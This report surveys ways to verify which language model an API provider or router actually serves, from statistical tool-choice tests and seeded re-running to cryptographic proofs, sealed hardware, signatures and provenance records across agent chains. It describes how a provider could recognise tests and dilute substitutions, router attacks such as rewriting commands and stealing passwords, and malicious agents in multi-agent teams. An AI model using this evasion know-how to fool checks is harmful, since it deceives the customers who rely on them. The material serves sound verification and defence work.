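Model Equality Testing raised 10 false alarms in 15 comparisons across five models, and a single space caused three of the false alarms. The sample is small, but API-TAIL also falsely flagged a provider that openly adds instructions to every prompt.

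These alarms have some basis. A provider that secretly adds instructions has changed the service and may be guilty of output tampering, but a customer who accused it of swapping the model would be wrong. The additions are also often trivial. The CISPA researchers compared the number of prompt tokens that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the number that each model's official message format should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints. Nine endpoints had a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens, and at five of them it was a single token. The research firm could do the same count before accusing anyone.

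Newer tests have not solved this problem. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compare how often it picks each option with how often the official service does. For some models, even minor configuration changes made the test reject the genuine model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a swapped model from other changes, such as added tools or document retrieval.

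### How AgentProv works

AgentProv uses only a model's choice of tools, not the text it writes. Developers now train models for tool use with different data and methods, and the resulting models have stable preferences among tools that do the same job. An agent can't work without tool calls, so the service has to return them. Small changes to the instructions rarely affect which tool a model picks.

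*AgentProv* contains some good evidence that these preferences come from training. In seven of eight model families, tool choices differed 1.8 to 3 times as much between families as within them. The exception was Hermes, whose developer gave the same extra chat training to several different base models. Each Hermes model's choices stayed closer to those of its own base model than to those of the other Hermes models. The test still separated all 66 pairs of 12 models after the researchers replaced every tool name with a random one, so the preferences don't depend only on familiar product names.

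The test has five steps:

1. Write 20 tasks and offer several equivalent tools for each. One task is to schedule a team meeting, with tools named "create_event", "schedule_meeting", "add_event" and "book_calendar_event" that have identical descriptions.
2. Send each task 50 times to the provider and 50 times to a trusted reference, shuffling the order of the tools each time.
3. Record which tool the model picks. A malformed call or no call at all also counts as a choice.
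4. Calculate the difference between the two sets of choices.
5. Flag the provider if the difference is too large to be chance, which the tester checks by shuffling the answers within each task, as in Model Equality Testing.

The difference in step 4 is

T = Σ (a − b)²

where a is the share of the reference's 1,000 answers that fell on a particular tool in a particular task, and b is the provider's share. Suppose that in the meeting task the reference picks the first three tools 30, 15 and 5 times, and the provider picks them 20, 20 and 10 times. The shares differ by 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, so this task adds 0.00015 to T. Over all 20 tasks, T was typically about 0.0015 for models from different families.

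The researchers tried the test on 36 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It flagged all 630 pairs of different models and never flagged a model compared with itself. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another, and found no difference between OpenAI's own service and OpenRouter for any of the nine. A full test takes 1,000 requests to the provider and costs less than a dollar. With 200 requests it caught 94% of the open-weight pairs, and with 100 it caught 66%.

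Model Equality Testing and RUT also caught all 630 pairs, so AgentProv's advantage is fewer false positives. In exchange, it is less sensitive to small changes. All three tests missed the 8-bit versions of two models. The other two tests caught both 4-bit versions, while AgentProv caught only one.

AgentProv can also miss a swap when only some of the answers come from the substitute model. When the researchers mixed answers from GPT-4o mini into those of GPT-4o, it raised an alarm when 60% came from GPT-4o mini, but not at 50%. With GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4, it raised one at 70% but not at 60%. The researchers argue that a cheater who has to serve the real model so often gains little, but half of the savings from a full swap can still be a lot of money.

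This makes their results for nine real OpenRouter endpoints hard to interpret, since nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. AgentProv passed seven, RUT passed two and Model Equality Testing passed one. Five of the nine had surplus prompt tokens, so hidden instructions may explain many of the extra alarms. But Model Equality Testing and RUT also flagged a Qwen3-8B endpoint that had no surplus. AgentProv passed that endpoint, which could happen if the provider had lowered the model's precision.

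### What a caller two hops away can do

AgentProv needs a trusted reference, which can be the tester's own copy of an open-weight model or the developer's official service for a closed one. The tester also has to write the list of tools and see which one the model calls. The research firm can do this, but the bicycle maker can't, because the sub-agent brings its own tools. The sub-agent's instructions might also distort the result. When the researchers put an agent framework's instructions before the test, AgentProv wrongly flagged two of six unchanged models.

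The bicycle maker's best option is to ask the research firm to run the test through the same router and account that the sub-agent uses, and to hand over the raw tool calls. The bicycle maker could collect the reference answers itself from a copy of the published weights, but it would still have to trust that the firm sent the test along the same route as its real work.

Without the research firm's help, the bicycle maker could test the sub-agent as a whole. It could send the same small tasks many times, record a visible choice, such as which of two equivalent databases the report cites, and repeat the test a few months later. A shift in those choices would show that the sub-agent had changed, but the cause might be new instructions from the firm rather than a different model. The test would also be slow and expensive. Running 20 tasks 50 times each, with 20 steps per task, would take 20,000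 model requests and, at ten tasks per working day, 100 working days.

If the bicycle maker runs some of the tools itself, such as a search of its own supplier files, it can see the sub-agent's calls to them. It could offer two equivalent search tools and track which one the sub-agent uses in ordinary work. The CISPA researchers didn't try this, and a single pair of tools would probably reveal much less than 20 sets would.

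### A provider that expects the test

The research firm has direct access to the service, but the provider may be expecting a test. The argument that such a provider can always cheat has four premises:

1. **Tests are finite.** Every test uses a limited set of prompts.
2. **Tests look unusual.** Few ordinary customers ask for random digits 80 times or send the same scheduling task 50 times.
3. **The provider can recognize them.** It reads every request before it answers.
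4. **It can treat them differently.** It can answer the tests with the claimed model and everything else with a cheaper one.

If all of this is true, the tester sees only answers from the claimed model, however many requests it sends. Imperfect recognition can still hide much of the substitution. If the provider recognizes a share r of the test requests and uses the substitute on a fraction ε of the rest, the substitute answers only ε(1 − r) of the test requests. A provider that recognizes 90% of test requests and swaps the model on all others would appear to dilute 10% of requests, a level that IRIS caught only 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues note that researchers have also made weaker models pass fingerprint tests.

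A provider that serves the claimed model only to suspected testers must still keep that model available and screen every request. It also saves nothing on any customer it mistakes for a tester.

### The experiments of Cai and colleagues

A provider may not need to recognize the tests to evade them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of detecting a substitute model, mostly with 8-bit versions of open-weight models as the substitutes.

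| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize 8-bit models by their text | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gets 50% |
| Ask the model what it is, 500 times per model | It named its family or developer at best; questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Model Equality Testing, smaller models, every answer from the 8-bit version | Power below 20%, and usually near the 5% expected from chance |
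| Model Equality Testing, larger models, 20% of answers from the 8-bit version | Power of about 5%, no better than chance |
| Compare scores on four benchmarks | Mostly too close to tell apart; Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version 77.8% |
| Compare exact answers at temperature zero | No exact match in 100 prompts between commercial services and a local copy |
| Compare log probabilities | The strongest signal, but values for the same model varied with software and hardware |

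Cai and colleagues also describe how a provider could recognize benchmark questions and answer them with the real model, but they didn't measure how well this would work. In the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they conclude that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable".

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence in the table. An 8-bit version is among the hardest substitutes to detect, partly because it is similar to the original. Cai and colleagues note that the same kind of classifier had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models in the same series with about 80% accuracy.

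Later tests have overcome some of these weaknesses. API-TAIL and IRIS, the test by Zhang and colleagues, can often catch dilution with a different model. The test by Miao and colleagues works on current models. Its 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of four claimed models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, those trials used complete swaps, and the researchers studied dilution only in simulations.

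Quantization remains difficult to detect. Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of their test, RUT, over every level of dilution from zero to complete substitution. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, RUT averaged 39% and Model Equality Testing 21%. For the 8-bit version, both averaged about 5% or less.

### Making tests harder to recognize

**Private and changing prompts** make a finite test harder to prepare for, because the provider hasn't seen the list. In an *AgentProv* experiment, a substitute adapted to 48 tasks passed on those but failed on 12 new ones. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose using a public set of prompts, so that anyone can repeat the test, and a secret set that the tester changes over time. If a service looks the same on the public prompts but different on the secret ones, the provider has probably adapted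 to the public ones.

Wu and colleagues point out that keeping test prompts secret only delays the problem, because prompts leak and a provider can learn to recognize those it sees repeatedly. New prompts may also look as unusual as the old ones. Few real customers give a model four tools with identical descriptions, as the CISPA researchers do in prompts they consider ordinary tool-use tasks.

**Tests drawn from real traffic** are the strongest of the replies because they weaken the premise that tests look unusual. RUT takes 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sends each one to the provider only once. The tester also generates 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model. RUT scores every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the provider's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the provider is running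 the same model, these positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest across the prompts.

WildChat is public, so a provider could store its prompts and recognize a test that uses them. The research firm would do better to use past requests from its own sub-agent. It could also skip the separate test, leaving the provider nothing to recognize, and score the answers the sub-agent receives during real work, much as API-TAIL scores test answers. This requires an open-weight model and the hardware to run it, and the firm would first have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own kind of request.

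A provider might try to evade RUT by using the substitute only on requests where its answers would look typical of the claimed model. It would then have to use the claimed model wherever the two differ most visibly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested RUT against someone who knows how it works.

Third-party auditors can make tests harder for the provider to recognize. Ristea and Mavroudis write that test requests need to blend in with normal traffic and come from varied locations, network addresses and accounts, which is easier for a specialized auditor to arrange than for a small research firm. However, the provider may learn which accounts belong to the auditor, and it can treat one customer honestly while cheating another. The auditor should therefore send at least some of its tests through the research firm's own account.

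Testing at random times also makes tests harder to recognize if the provider relies on a schedule, but not if it recognizes them by their content. Suppose a provider swaps models during the three busiest hours of each day. A daily test at 3 a.m. might never catch the swap, while a daily test at a random hour would have a 95% chance of falling in the busy period at least once in 23 days.

Repeated tests are useful even when nobody is cheating. Wu and colleagues ran 20 long tests on each of seven services that hosted a DeepSeek model. One service, StreamLake, had the smallest typical deviation from the reference but the second-largest single deviation, so a single test could easily have given the wrong impression of it.

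Frequent testing also picks up many harmless changes, so a tester who treated every change as a model swap would often raise false alarms. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026. The field in OpenAI's responses that identifies the server configuration took between 37 and 223 different values for each name. Even for the most stable name, a fixed version of GPT-4o from May 2024, the most common value appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

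Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside tests can detect unintended changes but can't prove a model's identity against a provider that has adapted to them. Their conclusion is convincing for tests that the provider can recognize, but less so for a firm that checks answers from its own work at unpredictable times, because a cheating provider then has few clues about when to be honest. Even that firm would learn only that the answers are consistent with the claimed model, and it would need the provider's cooperation to prove which model ran.

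## Proving which model ran

If the provider cooperates, the research firm can check the computation as well as the answers. The provider can attach a mathematical proof to each answer, run the model on hardware that reports what it has loaded, or let the firm repeat the computation. The firm also has to protect itself against the router, which can change a correct answer before it reaches the firm.

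### Re-running an answer

Rounding can make two unaltered copies of a model give different answers, especially if they run on different graphics processors or serving software, or are split across processors in different ways. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, vary even more, because the weights that handle one customer's token can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers and customers rarely have the identical hardware and suitable software that would let a customer check for identical answers.

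Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduce the problem by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. With the same seed, two copies of a model make the same random choices, so only rounding can separate their answers. The method works like this:

1. The customer and provider agree on the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed.
2. To choose a token, the provider takes each token's raw score ℓ, adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total.
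3. The customer feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the raw scores for every position in one pass.
4. The customer adds the same random numbers and finds the token v that should have won at each position. If the provider's answer has the token c there, the gap is δ = [ℓ(v) + T × g(v)] − [ℓ(c) + T × g(c)].
5. The customer averages the gaps over many tokens, after capping extreme values, and compares the result with honest runs.

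In the earlier example, we can use the log probabilities as raw scores, which are −0.11 for "Canberra" and −2.81 for "Sydney". Suppose the seed produces the random numbers 0.20 for "Canberra" and 1.10 for "Sydney". At a temperature of 1, adding these to the scores gives 0.09 and −1.71, so the provider should have picked "Canberra". If the answer contains "Sydney" instead, the gap is 1.80, far more than rounding would normally cause.

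More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 0.00 in honest runs, 0.04 with 4-bit weights and 0.51 with the wrong seed. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Each step of the sub-agent's work produces about 500 tokens, so the research firm could check steps one at a time. Dilution would then be much harder to hide, because the honest steps would no longer weaken the evidence from the others. The firm can also choose which answers to check after they arrive.

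The shared seed also prevents a provider from hiding a substitution by changing the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its answers were as surprising on average as the original model's. This defeated a test based on average surprisal, but the gaps measured with the shared seed still revealed the 4-bit model.

How well the method works depends on which setups count as honest. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run on different serving software had an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. The main results exclude that run. The firm would therefore need to use the provider's serving software, or take measurements in advance to set the gap it will accept.

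### Five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B

To run the test, the customer needs to know how the provider samples tokens and must be able to set the seed. At temperature zero there are no random choices, so anyone with the weights can run the test without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran it this way on five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per company.

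Groq's answers fell between those of the 16-bit reference and a version with 8-bit working memory, consistent with its advertised precision. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Re-running can therefore expose an added instruction, but the difference alone doesn't show whether the instruction or the model changed.

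A dishonest provider can also easily cheat temperature-zero tests by serving the claimed model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. The researchers also haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

### Records of the model's internal activity

While a model runs, it produces many intermediate values called activations. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way for the provider to record a small selection of them, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about four kilobytes for a 500-token answer. The customer later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the record.

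*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this method while training a reasoning model with help from computers its organizers had no reason to trust. Those computers submitted activation records with their answers, and validators checked the records up to 100 times faster than the answers had been generated. The validators could check a random sample and penalize cheating. Since the computers' operators couldn't predict which answers would be checked, they had a reason to be honest on all of them.

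*TOPLOC* reports perfect accuracy in detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision, with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues, however, write that its single threshold for all models fails on small changes such as quantization, although TOPLOC worked well in their experiments when they fitted a threshold to each case. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

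Activation records show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, run the claimed model over it once, and submit genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost the provider as much as using the claimed model to write the answer. However, they report that models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they write.

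If reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the claimed one, the trick would save about 65% on a long answer to a short prompt. It would save only about 15% on one of the research firm's requests, which have 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, because the claimed model would still have to read the whole prompt. Checking the tokens against a shared seed closes this loophole.

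Both kinds of re-running require the model's weights and the full prompt. The research firm can get both for its open-weight model, and it then has to trust only its own copy of the weights. Outsiders can't use either method on a closed model.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check that an answer came from a particular model without having the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The provider can't later match this code to different weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt.

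Checking a result can take much less computation than producing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing A × B by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. The customer can instead choose a random list r of 1,000 numbers and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes three million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems combine random checks like this with commitments, so the customer doesn't need the matrices themselves.

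These checks need exact numbers, but models normally round their calculations, and the results depend on the machine. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts a model to whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has only one correct result. The provider has to serve this converted version, which performs slightly worse. On two Qwen3 models, scores fell by at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K.

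Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Proving remains slow on ordinary processors even for tiny models, as *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found with GPT-2.

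Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, handles the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a different system that checks a random sample of the computation and doesn't require whole-number arithmetic.

| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Size of proof |
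|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve (*Bits Under ZK-LLM*) | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, without a graphics processor | Not given |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | A whole reply, by random sample | 450 seconds | 8.4 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | By default, one token that follows 1,024 others | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

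The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the next token, while Sable covers every token of a reply and the random choices behind them. FlashProve also hides the model's weights, whereas about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to run it. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for all 20 steps of the battery report would therefore cost about $1.28, take half an hour and fill almost three gigabytes. Proofs for the firm's 70-billion-parameter model would presumably cost more.

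*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that avoids most of the computation needed for a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, and the customer can check it in 12 milliseconds. But checking so little of the computation should give a weaker guarantee than proving all of it.

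### Proofs for closed models

FlashProve-Next is designed for companies that want to keep their weights, system prompts and hidden reasoning secret. The provider commits to all of these, serves the model normally and records the computation. After each reply, the system randomly selects parts of the computation for the provider to prove.

If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss the errors is 0.5^k. A cheater could keep generating new proofs until the samples in one missed every error, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. The standard version draws 105 samples from each of three groups. The version in the table needs only 51 per group because an outside party supplies the random number, which makes repeated attempts harder.

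At this setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, on every reply without failing the check. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much work. The standard setting is enough to catch a model swapped for a whole reply, because all of that reply's computation is wrong. In a test with fewer samples on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, FlashProve-Next accepted an honest reply and rejected 13 attacks, including 4-bit weights, a changed hidden prompt and a changed reply.

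The check can't detect a provider that saves computation by ignoring parts of a long prompt that barely affect the answer, because the resulting changes are no larger than those from ordinary rounding. Song estimates that this could save 34% to 55% of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, or 19% to 37% if the provider also has to record one more value. Agents often send prompts this long. The customer would pay for work the provider didn't do, though the effect on the answers should be small.

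Proving which model produced a reply took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore suggests that the provider commit to every reply but prove only a random 1%. If the provider swapped the model on 10% of replies, auditing about 30 replies would give a 95% chance of catching it. At a 1% audit rate, that takes about 3,000 replies in total, so a customer sending a million requests would find the swap early.

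A proof can't show that the committed model is the one the customer wanted. Anyone can calculate an open-weight model's commitment from its published weights, but customers of a closed model have to rely on the developer to say which commitment belongs to it. Song also describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a model has the advertised size but many of its hidden weights are zero or otherwise trivial, so running it takes little computation. A secret instruction would also pass if it was part of the original commitment, but not if it was added later.

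### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what is running there. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could use this to serve a model:

1. The provider starts a sealed virtual machine on a suitable processor from Intel or AMD and connects it to an Nvidia graphics processor that extends the protection to its own memory.
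2. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the operating system by calculating its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software does. The startup program then verifies the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. That software calculates the hash of the weights and creates a key for encrypted connections.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements.
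5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurements with the expected ones, and confirms that the connection uses the sealed machine's key.

A 4-bit version of a model has a different hash from the original, so the customer doesn't need statistics to tell them apart. Anyone can calculate the expected hash for open weights, but for a closed model the customer can check only that a name such as "GPT-6 Astra" always refers to the same weights. In either case, the software that runs the model has to be public, because a hash of the software is of little use to a customer who can't inspect the code. Inspecting the code also lets the customer check that the software doesn't add hidden instructions.

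Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100:

| Measurement | Requests at once | Ordinary machine | Sealed machine | Cost of sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

Providers normally serve many requests at once, so the last row matters most for their costs. On a request that costs 0.73 cents, like the earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro example, a 3% increase adds about 0.02 cents, compared with 6.4 cents for a Sable proof. However, Cai and colleagues tested only a small model on one processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) still lists the performance of sealed graphics processors at the scale of large models as an open problem.

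The customer must trust the chip manufacturer and the security of its hardware, which researchers have broken before. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of sealed area. Xie and colleagues also mention attacks that infer secrets from memory access patterns and attacks on sealed virtual machines. These risks are especially serious when checking for model substitution, because the suspect owns the machine and can physically tamper with it.

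Adoption is another obstacle, because a provider needs the right hardware and has to be willing to offer attestations. Song points out that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is researching ways to show that encrypted data is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. The research aims to protect data and weights, but a server that can prove what software it runs could also report which model it runs.

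An attestation covers only what is inside the sealed machine. Forough and colleagues warn that an agent's tools, stored documents and messages to other agents may remain outside it. In the battery example, an attestation from the inference provider wouldn't cover the sub-agent's software. It also wouldn't protect the answer if the encrypted connection ended at an ordinary router.

### Answers signed by the provider

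A provider can digitally sign each answer with a private key, and the customer can check the signature with the matching public key. If the router changes even one character of the answer, the check fails.

The signature should also cover the request. Otherwise, the router could change the prompt and return a validly signed answer to the wrong question, or reuse an old answer. Agents often receive answers piece by piece and may run a tool call before the answer is complete, and Xie and colleagues note that a check at the end would come too late. The sub-agent would have to wait for the signature before acting.

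Signatures take very little computation, but customers can use them only if providers offer them, and they don't stop a router from reading passwords in the request. They also don't prove which model ran, because a provider can sign a false model name. As Song puts it, a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

A provider's signed statement naming the model is useful evidence even if it is false. If a later test showed that a different model had answered, the provider couldn't blame the router for changing the name. The research firm would then know which company to pursue, even though any of three sellers could have been responsible for the downgrade.

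### A sealed router

Xie and colleagues protect answers without requiring anything new from the provider. Their router, AEGIS, keeps accounts, billing and provider selection on an ordinary computer, but handles the text of requests and answers inside sealed hardware. It works in three stages:

1. The operator publishes the source code and records its measurement in a public log. The customer inspects the code, builds it and confirms that the measurement matches.
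2. A small program on the customer's computer asks the router for an attestation. It sends no text until it has checked the measurement, the router's encryption key and a fresh random number that prevents the reuse of an old attestation.
3. The sealed part forwards the request unchanged to an address on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged. The operator sees the number of tokens, the timing and the size of the messages, but not the text.

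The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting a command, replacing a software package with a malicious one, attacking only under certain conditions, and stealing passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS protects each piece of an answer as it arrives, so the sub-agent doesn't have to wait for the full answer.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without sealed hardware added 3.7 milliseconds, so the protection accounted for 2 milliseconds of the delay. Setting up a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. Model calls in the same study took about a second, so most users wouldn't notice the delay.

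The guarantee depends on someone reading the code carefully. The sealed part has only 851 lines, and the researchers planted ten flaws in it to test whether coding agents could review it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two flaws Codex missed would have let the router's operator control the model name in the request and so silently substitute another model.

AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest. It delivers the request for the claimed model and returns the response, even if a cheaper model wrote it.

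### Applying the methods to the battery report

The table shows which changes the research firm would detect with each method. In the first three columns of results, the inference provider made the change, and in the last, the router did.

| Method | Swapped model | 4-bit version | Hidden instruction | Altered tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed | Yes | Yes | Usually, but it may look like a changed model | Only if the firm checks that answer before running the call |
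| TOPLOC | Yes, unless the claimed model also processed the text | Depends on the threshold | Yes, in its authors' tests | Only if the firm checks that answer before running the call |
| Full proof, as in Sable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sub-agent waits for the proof |
| FlashProve-Next | Yes, for a whole reply | Yes | Only if the provider added it after the commitment | Yes, if the sub-agent waits for the proof |
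| Sealed provider machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the software is public | Only if the encrypted connection runs all the way to that machine |
| Provider's signature | No | No | No | Yes |
| AEGIS | No | No | No | Yes |

The research firm could start by re-running a random sample of its answers, since it uses an open-weight model. This would catch a provider that regularly swapped or quantized the model, but it would probably miss a thief who changed one tool call in a million. To catch the thief, the firm needs signatures or a sealed router. The best combination would be a sealed router that forwards requests only to providers with sealed machines, but Xie and colleagues leave that to future work.

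The bicycle maker can't use any of these methods on its own. It would have to get the evidence from the research firm, along with some way to confirm that the evidence belongs to its report.

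## Carrying proof through a chain of agents

Suppose the inference provider runs the claimed model on sealed hardware and sends the research firm a valid attestation with every answer. The firm then has good evidence about all 20 steps, but the bicycle maker has only a report. If the firm forwards the attestations, the bicycle maker can confirm that some machine loaded the right model, but it can't tell whether the attestations came from work on this report or from a job the firm did for someone else last month.

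The bicycle maker has three separate questions:

- Who released these bytes?
- Who authorized each company in the chain to work on the task?
- Which model computed the answers?

Most protocols for chains of agents can show who released a result and who authorized the work, but not which model did it.

### Signing the output and the delegation

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes records for investigating incidents. When an agent releases an output, separate software run by the company that runs the agent hashes the output and signs the hash together with the company's name, an expiry time and a random number that helps detect reuse. The agent never holds the signing key. If a malicious document tricks the agent into writing something harmful, the software signs that too, so the record identifies the source of a bad output but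 doesn't prevent it.

The records also have to show who delegated the task to whom. Liu and Yu compare three designs:

- **Linked list:** each record contains a hash of the record above it, and only the company doing the work signs.
- **Merkle chain:** each record contains a single hash calculated from all the records above it, and again only the company doing the work signs.
- **Co-signed graph:** both companies sign every delegation between them.

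All three designs expose someone who removes or alters a record in the middle of the chain. But if a thief steals the research firm's key, a linked list or a Merkle chain lets the thief forge a valid record showing that the bicycle maker delegated a task to the firm. A co-signed graph prevents this because the thief doesn't have the bicycle maker's signature, but every delegation then fails if the bicycle maker's signing service doesn't respond.

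Liu and Yu measured the delay on a laptop, using an agent that called a tool and then a small Llama model. Over 30 tasks with each setup, the average time per task was 770.8 milliseconds without records, 826.2 with a linked list and 813.1 with a co-signed graph. The linked list was slower than the co-signed graph even though it requires less work, so part of these differences must be noise. Liu and Yu also timed steps of the co-signed graph separately, which is more useful. Creating the sub-agent's record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking the evidence took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to answer. On three Amazon servers, creating the records took 3.7 milliseconds and checking them took 5.0, not counting encryption or the model.

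These records don't identify the model, so the research firm could switch to a cheaper one without invalidating any signatures. Anyone who holds the firm's key, including the firm itself, can also rewrite records at the end of the chain that only the firm signed.

### Checking the last sender or the whole chain

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each do part of a task and pass the rest on. The user signs the original task, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Every later message contains its sender's signature and a hash of the previous message.

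An agent that receives this trace can check only the user's original request and the last sender's signature, or it can check every signature and hash. Suppose the research firm's agent passes its work to a translation agent, which secretly alters it and forwards everything to a search agent. If the search agent checks only the last sender, it accepts the trace because the translation agent's signature is valid. If it checks the whole trace, it finds that the research firm's signature no longer matches the altered message. Laws and colleagues recommend checking the whole trace, since either check takes almost no time compared with the model calls.

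An invalid signature doesn't always show which agent is at fault. If the search agent reports receiving a badly signed message, the translation agent may have sent one, or the search agent may be lying. The protocol therefore assigns blame to both. An agent that repeatedly appears in such pairs is more likely to be at fault.

When misbehavior broke no cryptographic rule, GPT-6.1 Sol read the trace and named a suspect. The researchers tested 13 kinds of attack on teams of four agents. Together, the signature checks and the model included the guilty agent among the suspects 98% of the time. Average precision was 83%, because four kinds of attack always implicated two agents. The model had been told that exactly one agent was malicious, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would accuse someone in an honest team, which a customer who suspects a downgrade would need to know.

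None of the 13 attacks was a model swap. In one, an agent asked another agent which model it was running. Laws and colleagues class this as an attempt to steal confidential information.

### Tokens that record permission

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which a digital token gains blocks as a task moves down the chain. For the battery report, the bicycle maker might sign a first block that allows searching, email, up to $5 of spending and three delegations. The research firm could then add a block that lets another agent search and spend up to 10 cents. Each agent can narrow the permissions it received but not widen them. The agent that finishes the work can add a completion block containing a hash of the result, its cost and the number of tokens used.

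Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds (0.086%) to tasks that took about 2.75 seconds. The protocol rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, including forged tokens and attempts to exceed the permitted scope.

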